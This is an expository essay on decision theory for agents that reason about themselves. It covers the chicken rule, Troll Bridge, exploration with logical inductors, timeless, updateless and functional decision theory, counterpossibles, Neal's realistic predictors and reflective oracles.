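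Programs that don't compare options can cooperate even if they prove their actions before taking them. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) analyses DupocBot(k), which cooperates if it finds a proof of length at most k that its opponent cooperates. If two copies play each other, such a proof would make both cooperate. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length therefore implies that the proof exists if k is large enough, so both cooperate. The copies are identical, so each has in effect proved its own action before taking it. This does no harm because DupocBot never works out what it would get by defecting.

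### When an agent can predict its predictor

Keeping the agent's action unproved may not be enough if the agent can prove too much about the predictor. In a version of Newcomb's problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, the predictor has less computing power than the agent. It cannot simulate the agent, but it can reason about how the agent makes decisions, and it fills the opaque box only if it can prove that the agent will take that box alone. The agent can simulate the predictor's entire computation.

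If the agent does this, it finds out whether the box is full or empty and can prove that the contents are the same whichever option it takes. Taking both boxes then pays $1,000 more, so it takes both. A predictor with a sound proof system can't prove that this agent takes one box, so it leaves the box empty and the agent gets $1,000. An agent that could prove only "if I take one box, the predictor will have expected it" would have taken one box and could have received the million.

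*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* also describes a simpler game in which the better predictor can lose. Two players each write down a number. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives that many dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. If you know your opponent can predict your number and will choose the best reply, you can write 9, and your opponent can do no better than write 1. A commenter compares this to the driving game, where a rock on the accelerator will beat any intelligent driver.

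The proof system matters as well as computing power. Suppose the predictor searches all proofs in Peano arithmetic, while the agent searches a limited number of proofs in set theory. The agent can't trace the predictor's search, but it can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound and that the prediction will therefore match its action, so it takes one box and gets the million. If the two swap searches, the agent can trace the predictor and takes both boxes.

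Vladimir_Nesov proposed extending the chicken rule to the predictor's action. If the agent proves within its first M steps that the predictor expects it to take one box, it takes both. The predictor would then have proved something false, so if both systems are sound, the agent finds no such proof in those steps. It may still be able to prove that if it takes one box, the predictor expects it to. It could then decide on one box early, before doing enough work to trace the predictor, and its decision might be simple enough for the predictor to foresee.

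Wei Dai raised the point mentioned earlier, that an agent can find the proof that traces a weaker program, as an objection to this proposal. Vladimir_Nesov answered that M is small compared with what the agent could do, so the agent decides before it reaches that proof. Wei Dai also asked how the agent should know which parts of the world to keep unpredictable. The answer was that the proposal is not yet a complete decision procedure, and that an agent should perhaps keep as many facts unpredictable as it can. Nobody has shown that, under this proposal, the agent finds the conditional proof in time or the predictor finds its own proof. Vladimir_Nesov listed proving that both settle on one box as an open problem.

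### Acting at random instead

Agents that reason with probabilities need something similar, because they cannot evaluate an option that has probability 0. Demski's *Troll Bridge* describes a series of rules that connect the chicken rule with random exploration. An agent could take any action to which it gives probability 0 or, more strictly, any action whose probability is below some small number ε. It could also take each action at random with probability ε. Each rule keeps the agent from becoming certain that it won't take an option. Benson-Tilsen warns that in one formal framework, the probability-0 rule may guarantee only an infinitesimal probability.

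*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, by Garrabrant, applies exploration to agents that use logical inductors. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to logical statements that it has not yet proved or refuted. It works like a market in which simple programs, called traders, bet on the statements. Suppose a rich trader bets that the agent will do badly if it takes the 10. The agent believes the market price and takes the 5. The bet only counted if the agent took the 10, so the trader loses nothing and can repeat the bet in every round. With exploration, the agent sometimes takes the 10 at random. The trader loses money each time this happens, and the agent eventually learns to take the 10 nearly every time.

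Exploration can be risky because some actions are disastrous even if the agent takes them only once. An agent that explores 1% of the time will take about 100 random actions in 10,000 decisions. The agent could explore less and less often, but *density zero exploration* points out that total exploration must still be infinite. If the agent explores with probability 1/2 on the first decision, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on, the expected total is only one random action, and a rich enough trader can survive that. With probabilities of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the expected total is infinite even though the rate falls towards zero. Rare exploration also makes estimates less reliable. *Musings on Exploration* notes that conditional probabilities magnify errors when the condition is unlikely. For example, dividing by a probability of 0.01 turns an error of 0.001 into 0.1.

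Random exploration also runs into the difficulty described earlier when the world contains several copies of the agent and each has its own random event. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the agent normally takes both boxes, but each copy has a 2% chance of choosing at random between the two options. The predictor's copy then takes only one box 1% of the time.

| | Same random event for both copies | Separate random events |
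|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff given one box | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |
| Expected payoff given both boxes | $1,000 | $11,000 |

With separate events, the agent concludes that it should keep taking both. Garrabrant finds the same failure in an agent that learns from experience. The agent gets a reward for taking the 10 and a much larger one if a predictor expects it to take the 5. The predictor cannot tell when the agent will explore, so exploring doesn't change its predictions. The agent therefore learns that it earns more reward by taking the 10, and it misses the larger reward.

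A possible reply is to let other agents predict the exploration. In *Predictable Exploration*, the agent uses a logical inductor that has run for less time to decide whether to explore, so that agents with more computing time can work out the result. This also makes its decisions less intelligent, so the post suggests that the agent first use the shorter run to choose a policy, which may involve exploring, and then follow that policy.

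### Different checks, different payoffs and unwelcome information

The order in which the oracle agent checks its actions in step 1 can prevent cooperation, even though a sound system never triggers the chicken rule. A model of a proof system is a mathematical structure in which the system's axioms are true, and the system can prove only what is true in all its models. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so it has some models in which the statement "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is true. In these models every statement counts as provable, so the chicken rule makes the agent take whichever action it checks first.

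Suppose two agents play the game with the $1,000,000 payoffs and are identical except that the first checks defection first and the second checks cooperation first. In the strange models, the first agent defects and gets $1,001,000, while the second cooperates and gets nothing. The first agent cannot prove that defecting pays $1,000, because this is false in those models. The only payoff it could prove for defecting is $1,001,000. If it did prove this and then defected, the second agent would have to cooperate. But the only payoff the second agent could prove for cooperating is 0, which is less than any payoff from defecting, so it never cooperates. The first agent therefore gives up in step 2.

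Both agents would cooperate if they checked their actions in the same order. They could also go through a shared list of proofs and respond to the first one that ruled out an action. This doesn't remove the general difficulty, because whatever the agents prove must still be true in the strange models. According to a discussion under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, the problem is trivial when the algorithms and payoffs are identical, and moderately difficult when the algorithms differ. When the payoffs differ, the participants had "no foothold at all".

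The chicken rule also restricts what the agent can know about itself. Suppose that just before choosing, the agent always pictures the number it will choose and no other. It learns from a brain scan that it will picture 5. If it chose the 10, it would also have to picture 10, which contradicts what it knows. It might therefore seem that the agent could derive any payoff for the 10 without proving anything about its choice.

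The oracle version protects the agent here. The contradiction amounts to a proof that the agent won't choose the 10, so the agent chooses the 10, which means the scan was wrong. The same thing happens if a supposedly perfect predictor tells the agent that it will choose the 5. Like Ismael's box with the two lights, an agent that follows the chicken rule will falsify any premise that reveals its action. Its axioms can include its own code and the code of its universe, but not a true report from which it could easily work out what it will do. A finite version may not find the contradiction if the proof is longer than its guard can check.

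Benson-Tilsen likewise complains that the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and asks whether the agent would delete the rule from its code if it could. But Benson-Tilsen's theorem about search orders suggests that some of this ignorance may be unavoidable for agents that know every logical consequence of their beliefs and compare options in this way.

### Troll Bridge

When the agent considers an option it won't take, it is asking what would happen if its own reasoning had broken down. This is because, in general, it takes that option only in the strange models, where its proof system is inconsistent and the chicken rule applies. The supposition makes no difference in many problems, because the payoff depends only on the action, but it does in Troll Bridge.

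Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat, whose earlier example about the consistency of Peano arithmetic has the same structure. An agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. Staying pays 0 and crossing safely pays 10. A troll under the bridge blows it up if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, in which case the agent gets −10. The agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove, and its search already protects it from ordinary spurious proofs. But it can prove that the bridge will blow up if it crosses:

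1. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves that crossing pays −10.
2. Suppose the agent crosses anyway. It can prove that staying pays 0, so it must also have proved a better payoff for crossing.
3. Peano arithmetic has then proved two different payoffs for crossing, so it proves that the agent does not cross. It can also check the agent's search and prove that the agent does cross. It is therefore inconsistent.
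4. The troll blows up the bridge, and crossing pays −10.
5. So if it is provable that crossing pays −10, then crossing does pay −10. Peano arithmetic can prove this, and by Löb's theorem it proves that crossing pays −10.

The agent stays where it is. Demski does not object to this choice, since an agent that acts only on proof can't prove that its logic is consistent and so can't prove that the bridge is safe. But it seems wrong for the agent to be certain that the bridge would blow up.

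When the agent reasons with probabilities, it makes the wrong choice. Suppose it gives probability 1 to everything provable and probability 0 to everything refutable. Its chicken rule is to cross if it gives crossing probability 0. Otherwise, it takes the option with the higher expected payoff. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. If it were provable that crossing yields −10, the agent would expect −10 from crossing, and only the chicken rule could make it cross. The troll would then blow up the bridge, so crossing would yield −10. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable that crossing yields −10, so the agent stays.

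The argument still works if the loss from an explosion is only 0.000001 instead of 10. An agent that thought there was a 1% chance of an explosion would then value crossing at about 9.9, so it should cross. But the proof makes the agent certain of an explosion, however small the loss.

Exploration does not help if the troll also blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses at random. An agent that uses a logical inductor may cross safely many times, earning 10 each time, and then stop because it has found the proof. A simple learning agent that does no logical reasoning can keep crossing if it starts out expecting crossing to go well.

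Some commenters on *Troll Bridge* defended the agent. According to one, the agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so it has proved its own consistency, so it is inconsistent. Demski conceded that this may be reasonable for an agent that requires proof, but not for one that can weigh risks. Demski compared the mistake to that of a chess player who sees that putting the queen in danger will force checkmate in four moves, but rejects the move because only bad players endanger their queens and a bad player would fail to complete the checkmate.

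Another commenter thought the agent's conditional is correct for someone watching it. An observer who knows the agent's code and sees it start to cross should expect an explosion, but the agent should consider only what crossing would cause. Demski agreed that this is the problem. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* similarly diagnoses the problem in Eisenstat's example as the agent reasoning backwards from its action to the proof search that caused it. The remedy described earlier, cutting the link between an action and the reasons for it, works in causal models but has no good equivalent yet for logical facts.

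The chicken rule protects an agent that compares options by proof from spurious proofs, which Demski considers much more common than problems like Troll Bridge. But it also makes the agent evaluate the options it rejects by imagining that its logic has failed. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski later proposed that an agent should not use the corresponding conditional to calculate what would happen if it took an option. The agent's expectation would match the conditional in situations that actually arise but could differ from it in merely hypothetical ones, such as crossing the troll's bridge. An agent could then learn from safe crossings that bridges like this one are safe, and keep that expectation even if its logic implied otherwise. Demski had not yet found a way to construct such an agent.

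## Treating the choice as the output of a mathematical function

An agent that reasons only forwards from a choice needs to know what depends on that choice. According to causal decision theory, only the effects of the physical act depend on it. Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory start with the output of the computation that produces the act. The agent asks what would follow if that computation gave a particular output wherever it or an equivalent computation occurs. In Newcomb's problem, it occurs both in the agent and in the predictor's model of the agent.

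### Two calculators

Yudkowsky argued for this idea in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* with a puzzle about correlation. Suppose someone puts copies of one letter into two envelopes and sends one to Mars and the other to Venus. If you have not read the letter, you can learn what is in the Mars envelope by opening the Venus envelope. Neither envelope affects the other, but their contents have a common cause. If you have already read the original, you learn nothing new about one envelope by opening the other.

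Causal graphs follow the same rule. A graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effects. A node's parents are its direct causes, and its descendants are all the nodes you can reach by following arrows away from it. If neither of two variables causes the other, and you know all their common causes but none of their common effects, your uncertainty about one should be independent of your uncertainty about the other.

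Now suppose the envelopes are replaced with two calculators, each about to work out 123 × 456. You inspect every physical detail of both before they leave Earth, but you don't do the multiplication. You know everything physical that the calculators have in common, so the rule implies that you should learn nothing about one display from seeing the other. But when the calculator on Venus shows 56,088, you rightly expect the same number on Mars. Yudkowsky solves this by adding a node for the unknown value of 123 × 456, with an arrow to each display. You can then infer the node's value from the display on Venus and use it to predict the display on Mars.

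An agent can read its own source code and the predictor's without working out what its own code will return. Its beliefs about its act and about what is in the opaque box are then still correlated, even though it knows all their physical common causes. The causal graph therefore needs a node for the output of the agent's computation, with arrows to the act and to the prediction.

This is a convincing account of what someone who hasn't done the calculation should expect. But someone who has multiplied 123 by 456 has no uncertainty left to explain, so they don't need the extra node. Likewise, the calculator argument would give an agent that had already worked out its own output no reason to keep the node. Timeless theory would still require it, because the agent supposes that its output is different.

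### Cutting the output from its causes

Suppositions work here as they do in Sjölander's structural equations: one replaces the equation for a variable with a new value and recalculates its descendants, while its parents keep their probabilities. Causal decision theory applies this procedure to the physical act, and timeless theory applies it to the output of the computation. In the notation used earlier, where ">" stands for "if this were so, that would result", timeless theory scores an action A by

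V(A) = Σ P(this computation outputs A > O | rest of the universe) × U(O)

In Newcomb's problem, the calculation goes like this:

1. The agent cuts the output node from its parents, which include the agent's initial beliefs, its desires and the formula it is using.
2. It sets the node to "one box" and recalculates the descendants. Its body takes one box, the predictor expects one box, and the opaque box contains the million.
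3. It sets the node to "both boxes" and recalculates again. Its body takes both, the predictor expects both, and the opaque box is empty.
4. It outputs "one box", which has the better result.

The cut blocks the mistaken inference about A6 in Drescher's example. Yudkowsky suggests that it may also prevent an infinite regress, in which the formula has to model its own output before it can produce it.

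Timeless theory does not treat every correlation as influence. Suppose a gene gives people a taste for cigarettes and also causes cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. The gene is not a descendant of the agent's output, so someone who enjoys smoking should smoke. They can already infer from their taste for cigarettes that they probably have the gene. Causal theory also recommends smoking, but Yudkowsky objects to its reasoning because it assigns smokers the same chance of cancer as everyone else. In Newcomb's problem, the same kind of mistake costs the agent a million dollars.

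Drescher, who called the theory elegant, pointed out that one can also state it from the viewpoint of a particular physical agent. This agent asks what would follow if it acted differently, and counts the effects of the same computation wherever something approximately carries it out. This raises the problem of how close the approximation must be, which comes up later.

### Influencing a program that has no input

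Someone who draws a causal graph decides where the arrows go. If the universe is a program, the agent has to find the dependences itself, and Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, shows why it can't do this simply by reading the code. (Nesov is the Vladimir_Nesov who proposed the finite chicken rule.) Engineers usually start a control problem with a function whose input they can choose, but world(), the program for Newcomb's problem, has no input. It calls agent() twice, but those calls don't reliably identify what the agent controls. Since agent() has no input either, one could replace both calls with its code, and nothing in the resulting program would be marked as belonging to the agent.

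In Nesov's second version, the predictor uses a different program, agent2(), which returns the same number as agent() but may not resemble it in any other way:

```
def world2():
    opaque  = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
    visible = 1000 if agent() == 2 else 0
    return opaque + visible
```

An agent that searched this code for its own name would find it only in the second line of the body. It would conclude that its choice affects only the visible $1,000, so it would take both boxes.

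A third version is even more misleading:

```
def world3(action):
    opaque  = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
    visible = 1000 if action == 2 else 0
    return opaque + visible
```

Here the universe takes the agent's action as an input. If agent2() returns 1, world3(1) is 1,000,000 and world3(2) is 1,001,000. If agent2() returns 2, the results are 0 and 1,000. These are the four payoffs in the original table, and taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in each case. But the action is always the output of agent(), which agent2() matches, so only two of the four payoffs can occur. Nesov recommends substituting agent() into world3(), which gives a program that takes no input and is equivalent to world2(), and working out the dependences from scratch.

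An agent that reasons by proof can do this. It first proves that agent2() and agent() return the same number, and then derives a payoff for each option as in the original program. Nesov calls the combined result a "moral argument", meaning a proved statement that justifies an action:

(agent() == 1 implies world2() == 1000000) and (agent() == 2 implies world2() == 1000)

Nesov argues that an agent can influence a program even though the code already fixes its output. The agent doesn't know that output, and it can settle whether statements about what it returns are true without first discovering whether they are. By returning 1, it makes "agent() == 1" true, so by the first implication it gets the million. The second implication is then vacuously true, but the agent normally can't prove this before it acts, so both options seem to lead to consistent worlds. The agent doesn't need to start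 with a list of possible worlds, because it derives them by reasoning about the actual one.

But the agent can't always find these dependences by proof. If it can't prove that agent2() matches it, it can't work out what the opaque box contains under either supposition, so it proves no payoff for either action. It avoids the mistake of holding the prediction fixed, but it still has no basis for choosing.

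### The mathematical intuition module

Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, which came before Nesov's post, was the first scheme in which an agent infers such dependences automatically. According to Nesov, Dai assigned the inference to a "mathematical intuition module" and did not specify how it works. Its job is to estimate how probable each course of events would be if the agent's program gave a certain output. If M is the module's probability and h is a possible history of the world, the score of an output y is

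V(y) = Σ M(h, if the program outputs y) × U(h)

The agent gives the output with the highest score. In later versions of the theory, y is a policy, meaning a rule that specifies an action for each possible observation.

Soares and Fallenstein describe two ways to replace the module with something definite. The first uses a graph of causal and logical connections, in which the agent sets the node for its algorithm to each policy in turn and recalculates the rest. The second is their proof search, which starts with the best outcome. In this second version the environment is also an algorithm, so nobody has to mark where the agent is. Proving something about the environment requires finding every copy of the agent and working out what each one does. This version is precise but open to the problems with proofs described earlier.

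The theory is "updateless" because the agent chooses its policy without first narrowing the possibilities to those that fit its observations. Suppose you are dying in a desert, and a driver who can predict your choices will take you to the city only if you will pay $100 on arrival. Once you are in the city, paying gains you nothing. But if your policy is to pay, you are rescued and lose $100, and if it is not to pay, you are left in the desert, so an updateless agent pays. A timeless agent also pays, because it recalculates what the driver would have done even though it knows that the driver stopped.

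According to Yudkowsky, updateless agents can go further and give weight to worlds they know are logically impossible. Suppose a predictor imagines a world in which the third decimal digit of pi is 3 (it is actually 1) and works out what the agent would do there. The agent takes that imagined copy of itself into account when it chooses a policy. Its beliefs about pi can fully agree with the complete description, but the weights it uses to choose a policy do not follow those beliefs.

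### Functional theory's choice rule

Yudkowsky and Soares define the dependence more explicitly, saying that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both "subjunctively depends" on that function. Two working calculators that add 6,288 and 1,048 both show 7,336, even if humans built one and aliens built the other on the far side of the universe. Causal dependence is a special case, so if a scribe writes down what a calculator shows, the scribe's note also depends on the sum. Coincidence does not count as dependence. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

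A functional agent uses this rule:

FDT(P, G, x) = the action a with the highest E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P stands for the agent's beliefs, x for its observations and V for the utility it receives. G is a graph of what depends on what, including logical dependence, and "do" means cutting a node from its parents and recalculating its descendants. The function appears inside its own definition, but this is harmless because the agent only needs a name for the output, which quining supplies, and doesn't have to know the output's value.

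Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operator that takes any logical sentence and produces the agent's beliefs about a scenario where the sentence is true. They did not know how to define one, so their rule takes the graph G as given.

The rule lets an agent predict its own choice without distorting its comparison of the options. Suppose a functional agent is almost certain that it will take one box and that the box is therefore full. To evaluate taking both, it supposes that its function outputs "both boxes", and under G the box is then probably empty. Its belief that the box is full doesn't affect this evaluation, so it has no reason to switch to taking both. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such suppositions to notes on scratch paper, which an agent makes from its beliefs but does not believe. A functional agent therefore avoids the evidential agent's division by zero.

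The same method gives a more surprising recommendation when both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the large box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box on seeing it full. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and the agent would take both boxes if it saw the large one empty. On seeing the box full, the agent calculates:

- **Output "one box":** 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
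- **Output "both boxes":** 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The agent leaves the $1,000 behind, although it can see the million. When it considers taking both boxes, it imagines that the box holding the million would probably have been empty. This supposition conflicts with both what the agent sees and what its function outputs.

### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

All but one of the suppositions these theories compare contradict both the complete description and mathematics. The agent therefore relies on counterpossibles, such as "if this program returned 2, the box would be empty". It needs an account on which this conditional is true and "if this program returned 2, the box would contain a billion dollars" is false. Neither material implication nor Stalnaker's nearest possible worlds can distinguish the two.

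Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the lack of such an account is their theory's main disadvantage compared with causal theory, but they consider the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason comfortably about unsettled conjectures, even though either the conjecture or its negation is impossible. A functional agent also needs only a narrow kind of counterpossible, such as how a prediction would change if the agent's output did. And people are fairly good at noticing when others are predicting them and thinking about what that implies.

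The comparison with mathematicians gives less support than it seems to. Someone exploring an unsettled conjecture does not know that it is false and would drop the supposition on finding a disproof, whereas a functional agent has to keep using its supposition even when it is nearly certain that the supposition is false. The point about everyday skill is stronger, but people may be imagining something possible. When I ask what my friend would have expected if I were less punctual, I can imagine being a slightly different person, which is possible.

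That is close to Schwarz's proposal that the agent should suppose it is the kind of agent who chooses A. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar variant, in which the agent asks what would happen if it used some other decision function f. They reply that the predictor predicts the agent's actual function, d. For the prediction to match the act, the agent has to suppose that everyone who predicts d treats it as if it behaved like f, which brings back the impossible supposition. This reply is good when the predictor's code contains a fixed program such as agent2(), but weaker when the predictor examines whoever walks in, because a different person would have led the predictor, through ordinary causation, to build a different model.

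Soares and Fallenstein are less confident that the difficulty is only technical. They ask which laws of logic would be violated if a deterministic algorithm had a different output, and how the violation would affect other statements, but write that "it is not clear that these questions are meaningful". Suppose an agent chooses by adding 3 and 4 and comparing the sum with 7. To imagine a different choice, we might suppose that 3 + 4 is 8. If this holds everywhere, it also changes the calculations behind bank balances and bridges. If we limit it to the agent and its copies, we need to know what counts as a copy, and arithmetic doesn't determine how far the change should extend.

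### Agents as equations

One way to make part of the problem precise is to describe agents in provability logic, the logic of the symbol □ for "is provable". Let A mean that the agent takes one box and M that the opaque box contains the million. Suppose the agent takes one box exactly when it can prove that doing so brings the million:

A ↔ □(A → M)

The symbol ↔ means that both sides have the same truth value. If the predictor is provably accurate, M is equivalent to A, and the equation becomes A ↔ □(A → A). Since "A implies A" is provable, the agent takes one box. By a theorem of provability logic, every equation in which A appears on the right only inside a □ has exactly one solution, if provably equivalent formulas count as the same. Logicians call this formula a modal fixed point, which is a different sense of "fixed point" from a prediction that stays true after it becomes known.

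Suppose a perverse predictor fills the box exactly when the agent takes both. M is then equivalent to not-A, and the equation becomes A ↔ □(not-A). If the proof system proved not-A, it would also prove □(not-A), and therefore A, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore does not prove not-A, so the agent takes both boxes and receives $1,001,000.

This determines precisely what a self-referential agent does, but it is less informative about the option the agent rejects. In the case of the perverse predictor, "the agent takes one box" is equivalent to "the proof system is inconsistent", so supposing that the agent takes one box means supposing that its logic has failed, as in Troll Bridge. The equations have definite solutions, but we still need a separate argument that an agent should base its choice on the conditionals they contain.

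### Which computation is the agent?

To apply functional theory, we must also specify which function the agent computes and what else computes it. Soares and Fallenstein doubt that an agent could reliably recognise its own algorithm in another programming language or in deliberately obscured code. Imperfect copies also matter. In one of their examples, two players each receive 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector receives 3 and the other player nothing. The opponent does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. If the agent's graph includes this connection, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. If the graph includes only exact copies, the opponent's action seems independent of the agent's, and defecting seems better by 1.

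The philosopher William MacAskill has objected that there may be no fact about which algorithm a physical system runs. For example, a foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever ours would show none, and no sign where ours would show one. If the sign means the same there as here, the two calculators run different algorithms. If it means the opposite, they run the same algorithm and only display the answer differently. The calculators' physical workings don't determine which of these is true.

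A defender can answer that the agent doesn't need the two algorithms to be identical. Someone who reads one display can work out the other, whatever the minus sign means. Nesov's method works with any provable relation between outputs. If the predictor's program always returned 2 when agent() returned 1, and 1 when it returned 2, the agent could use that relation as easily as an exact match. This reply seems right for programs, but it leaves open which program describes a human brain. What counts as a copy of a person could depend on how detailed the description is.

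Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the lack of a defined dependence relation by pointing out that causal theory also takes a graph as input. They acknowledge that the comparison is not equal, because the computer scientist Judea Pearl has explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, and nobody has done the same for logical dependence. They call this gap perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Soares and Fallenstein add that causal theory isn't complete in this respect either. Its graph has a single node for the agent's action, but a detailed description of the world contains only transistors or neurons, and someone has to decide which of them make up the action.

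### A predictor that could really exist

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, tests functional theory on predictors that people could build. Neal's predictor sorts participants into categories by ordinary facts about them and records how often earlier people in each category took one box. In one example, the participants come from a town settled by Norwegians and Italians. The predictor may use church membership, library records or bowling scores, and is right 80% of the time. Evidential theory recommends taking one box, because its expected value is $800,000, compared with $201,000 for both. Neal argues that you should take both, because no causal explanation you could discover for the predictor's success would change what is in the box.

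In Neal's simpler "impersonal" version, the predictor makes the same prediction for everyone. It fills the opaque box for all participants if most of the population would take one box, and for none otherwise. Participants know that the share of one-boxers is either R or 1 − R, but not which. The usual argument that one-boxers end up richer fails here because everyone finds the same amount in the opaque box, so those who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more.

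Neal then presents functional theorists with a dilemma. Their theory might recommend taking both boxes, because a predictor that uses categories has no model of your reasoning. But one-boxers still do better on average in the version with separate categories, so the theory would lose its claim to succeed where causal theory fails. The theory might instead recommend taking one box, because the earlier participants also had decision functions. You would then have to suppose that all those people had acted differently, which Neal considers "a rather extravagant hypothetical".

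Treating other people's choices as outputs of your own function is not obviously extravagant by the theory's own standards, since people who compute the same function are like the two calculators. Suppose that in the impersonal version 35% of people always take one box, 35% always take both, and the remaining 30% reason exactly as you do. If your shared function outputs "one box", 65% of people take one box and the predictor fills the boxes. If it outputs "both", only 35% take one box and the predictor leaves the boxes empty. Functional theory should then recommend one box. If only 3% of people reasoned as you do and committed two-boxers were a majority, your output would make no difference to the boxes, and the theory should recommend both. The theory can handle both cases once the numbers are given, but real people's reasoning only resembles yours, and the theory has no standard for how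 much resemblance is enough.

Neal also argues that nearly perfect prediction of a human being would require a detailed simulation of that person's thoughts. If a simulated mind is conscious, you cannot tell whether you are the real participant or the simulation. Assume that the two are equally likely and that you care about the real participant's winnings either way. If you are real, taking one box loses $1,000. If you are the simulation, it causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the box. The average gain is

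½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500

Causal theory therefore also recommends taking one box, and functional theory seems unnecessary. Neal finds it hard to say whether any predictor is too accurate to be relying on categories but not accurate enough to contain a conscious copy.

Neal gives a further case against the idea that you and your simulations must all make the same choice. The predictor runs three simulations and bases its prediction on the majority's choice. The best plan is for you and each simulation to take one box with a probability of about 0.99983, which earns eight cents more on average than always taking one box. You and the simulations can then act differently, but you all use the same probability, so a functional theorist can treat it as the output of the shared function.

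The argument about simulation depends on the participant being human, and Neal sets aside artificial participants. A program can clearly be predicted accurately without a full simulation. The program agent2() can return the same number as agent() without otherwise resembling it, and a predictor can prove what agent() returns without running it. Neither agent2() nor the predictor has to contain anything that could wonder whether it is the simulation. Causal theory still recommends both boxes in world2(), and the agent that follows it gets $1,000.

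## Agents whose predictions of their own actions come true

An agent could use a prediction of its own action as a premise. The prediction would then have to be a fixed point, meaning that it is still correct after the agent has used it. By contrast, the chicken rule keeps an agent from proving what it will do, and functional theory lets the agent predict its action but has it ignore that prediction when it compares options.

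In the 5-or-10 universe, the payoffs don't depend on what the agent predicts. The agent outputs 10 after its trial runs, whether it first predicted 5 or 10. Only the prediction of 10 is therefore correct, and it does no harm. Self-predictions cause more trouble when they affect the payoffs.

### When a prediction changes the payoffs

Suppose you will spend the day either at the beach, which is worth 10 to you, or in the park, which is worth 5. Beforehand you announce p, the probability that you will go to the beach. A rival reads the announcement and goes to the beach with probability p and to the park otherwise. If you meet, your day is worth nothing, so the expected values are:

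V(beach) = 10 × (1 − p)

V(park) = 5 × p

If you announce that you will go to the beach with probability 0.9, the beach is worth 1 and the park 4.5. You will certainly go to the park, so you should have announced 0. If you announce 0.5, the beach is worth 5 and the park 2.5, so you should have announced 1. The only consistent prediction is 2/3, which makes both options worth about 3.33. For it to be correct, you must then randomise, going to the beach with probability exactly 2/3. You lose nothing by doing so, but the payoffs give you no reason to prefer that probability to any other.

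If the rival is instead a friend who responds to the announcement in the same way, and your day is worth nothing unless you meet, then the beach is worth 10p and the park is worth 5(1 − p). This gives three consistent predictions.

| Announced p | Value of the beach | Value of the park | What you do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | Go to the beach |
| 1/3 | 3.33 | 3.33 | Go to the beach with probability 1/3 |
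| 0 | 0 | 5 | Go to the park |

If you announce 0, you predict your action correctly and choose the better place given the announcement. But you get only half as much as you would have by announcing 1.

These calculations hold the announcement fixed while comparing the two places, as causal theory requires. If the friend instead predicted your choice by computing your decision function, functional theory would compare 10 for the beach with 5 for the park and recommend the beach.

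### Reflective oracles

The fixed points of one small problem are easy to find, but an agent that reasons about a universe containing itself and other agents like it needs predictions that are consistent for all of them at once. In 2015 Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described an imaginary device they called a reflective oracle, which supplies such predictions. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) extends the reflective oracle.

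One gives the oracle a program and a number p, and asks whether the program outputs 1 with probability above p. The program may flip coins, and it may consult the same oracle. The oracle follows these rules:

- If the probability is above p, it answers yes.
- If the probability is below p, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

Some programs may never stop. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle divides the remaining 0.2 between the two outputs, so it may treat the probability of a 1 as any number from 0.3 to 0.5.

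The following program asks the oracle about itself and does the opposite:

```
def opposite():
    if oracle(opposite, 1/2) == "yes":
        return 0
    else:
        return 1
```

By the diagonal argument, no definite answer to this question can be correct. But the oracle can give a random one. Let q be the probability that the program returns 1:

1. Suppose q is above 1/2. The oracle has to answer yes, so the program always returns 0 and q is 0, a contradiction.
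2. Suppose q is below 1/2. The oracle has to answer no, so the program always returns 1 and q is 1, a contradiction.
3. So q is exactly 1/2. Since the program returns 1 only when the answer is no, the oracle has to answer yes half the time.

The oracle gives the correct probability of each output without revealing which output will occur on a particular run. A complete description of a universe with such an oracle would also specify how the oracle's random answers turn out, which the program cannot learn by querying the oracle.

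A program can use the oracle to estimate its own probabilities. It first asks whether a probability is greater than 1/2, then asks about 3/4 if the answer was yes or 1/4 if it was no, and so on. Each question halves the range, so ten questions narrow it to less than 0.001. The search uses the program's code without running it, which avoids the endless chain of copies that self-simulation would create. But the program can't confirm that a probability is exactly 1/2, because the oracle may answer at random in that case.

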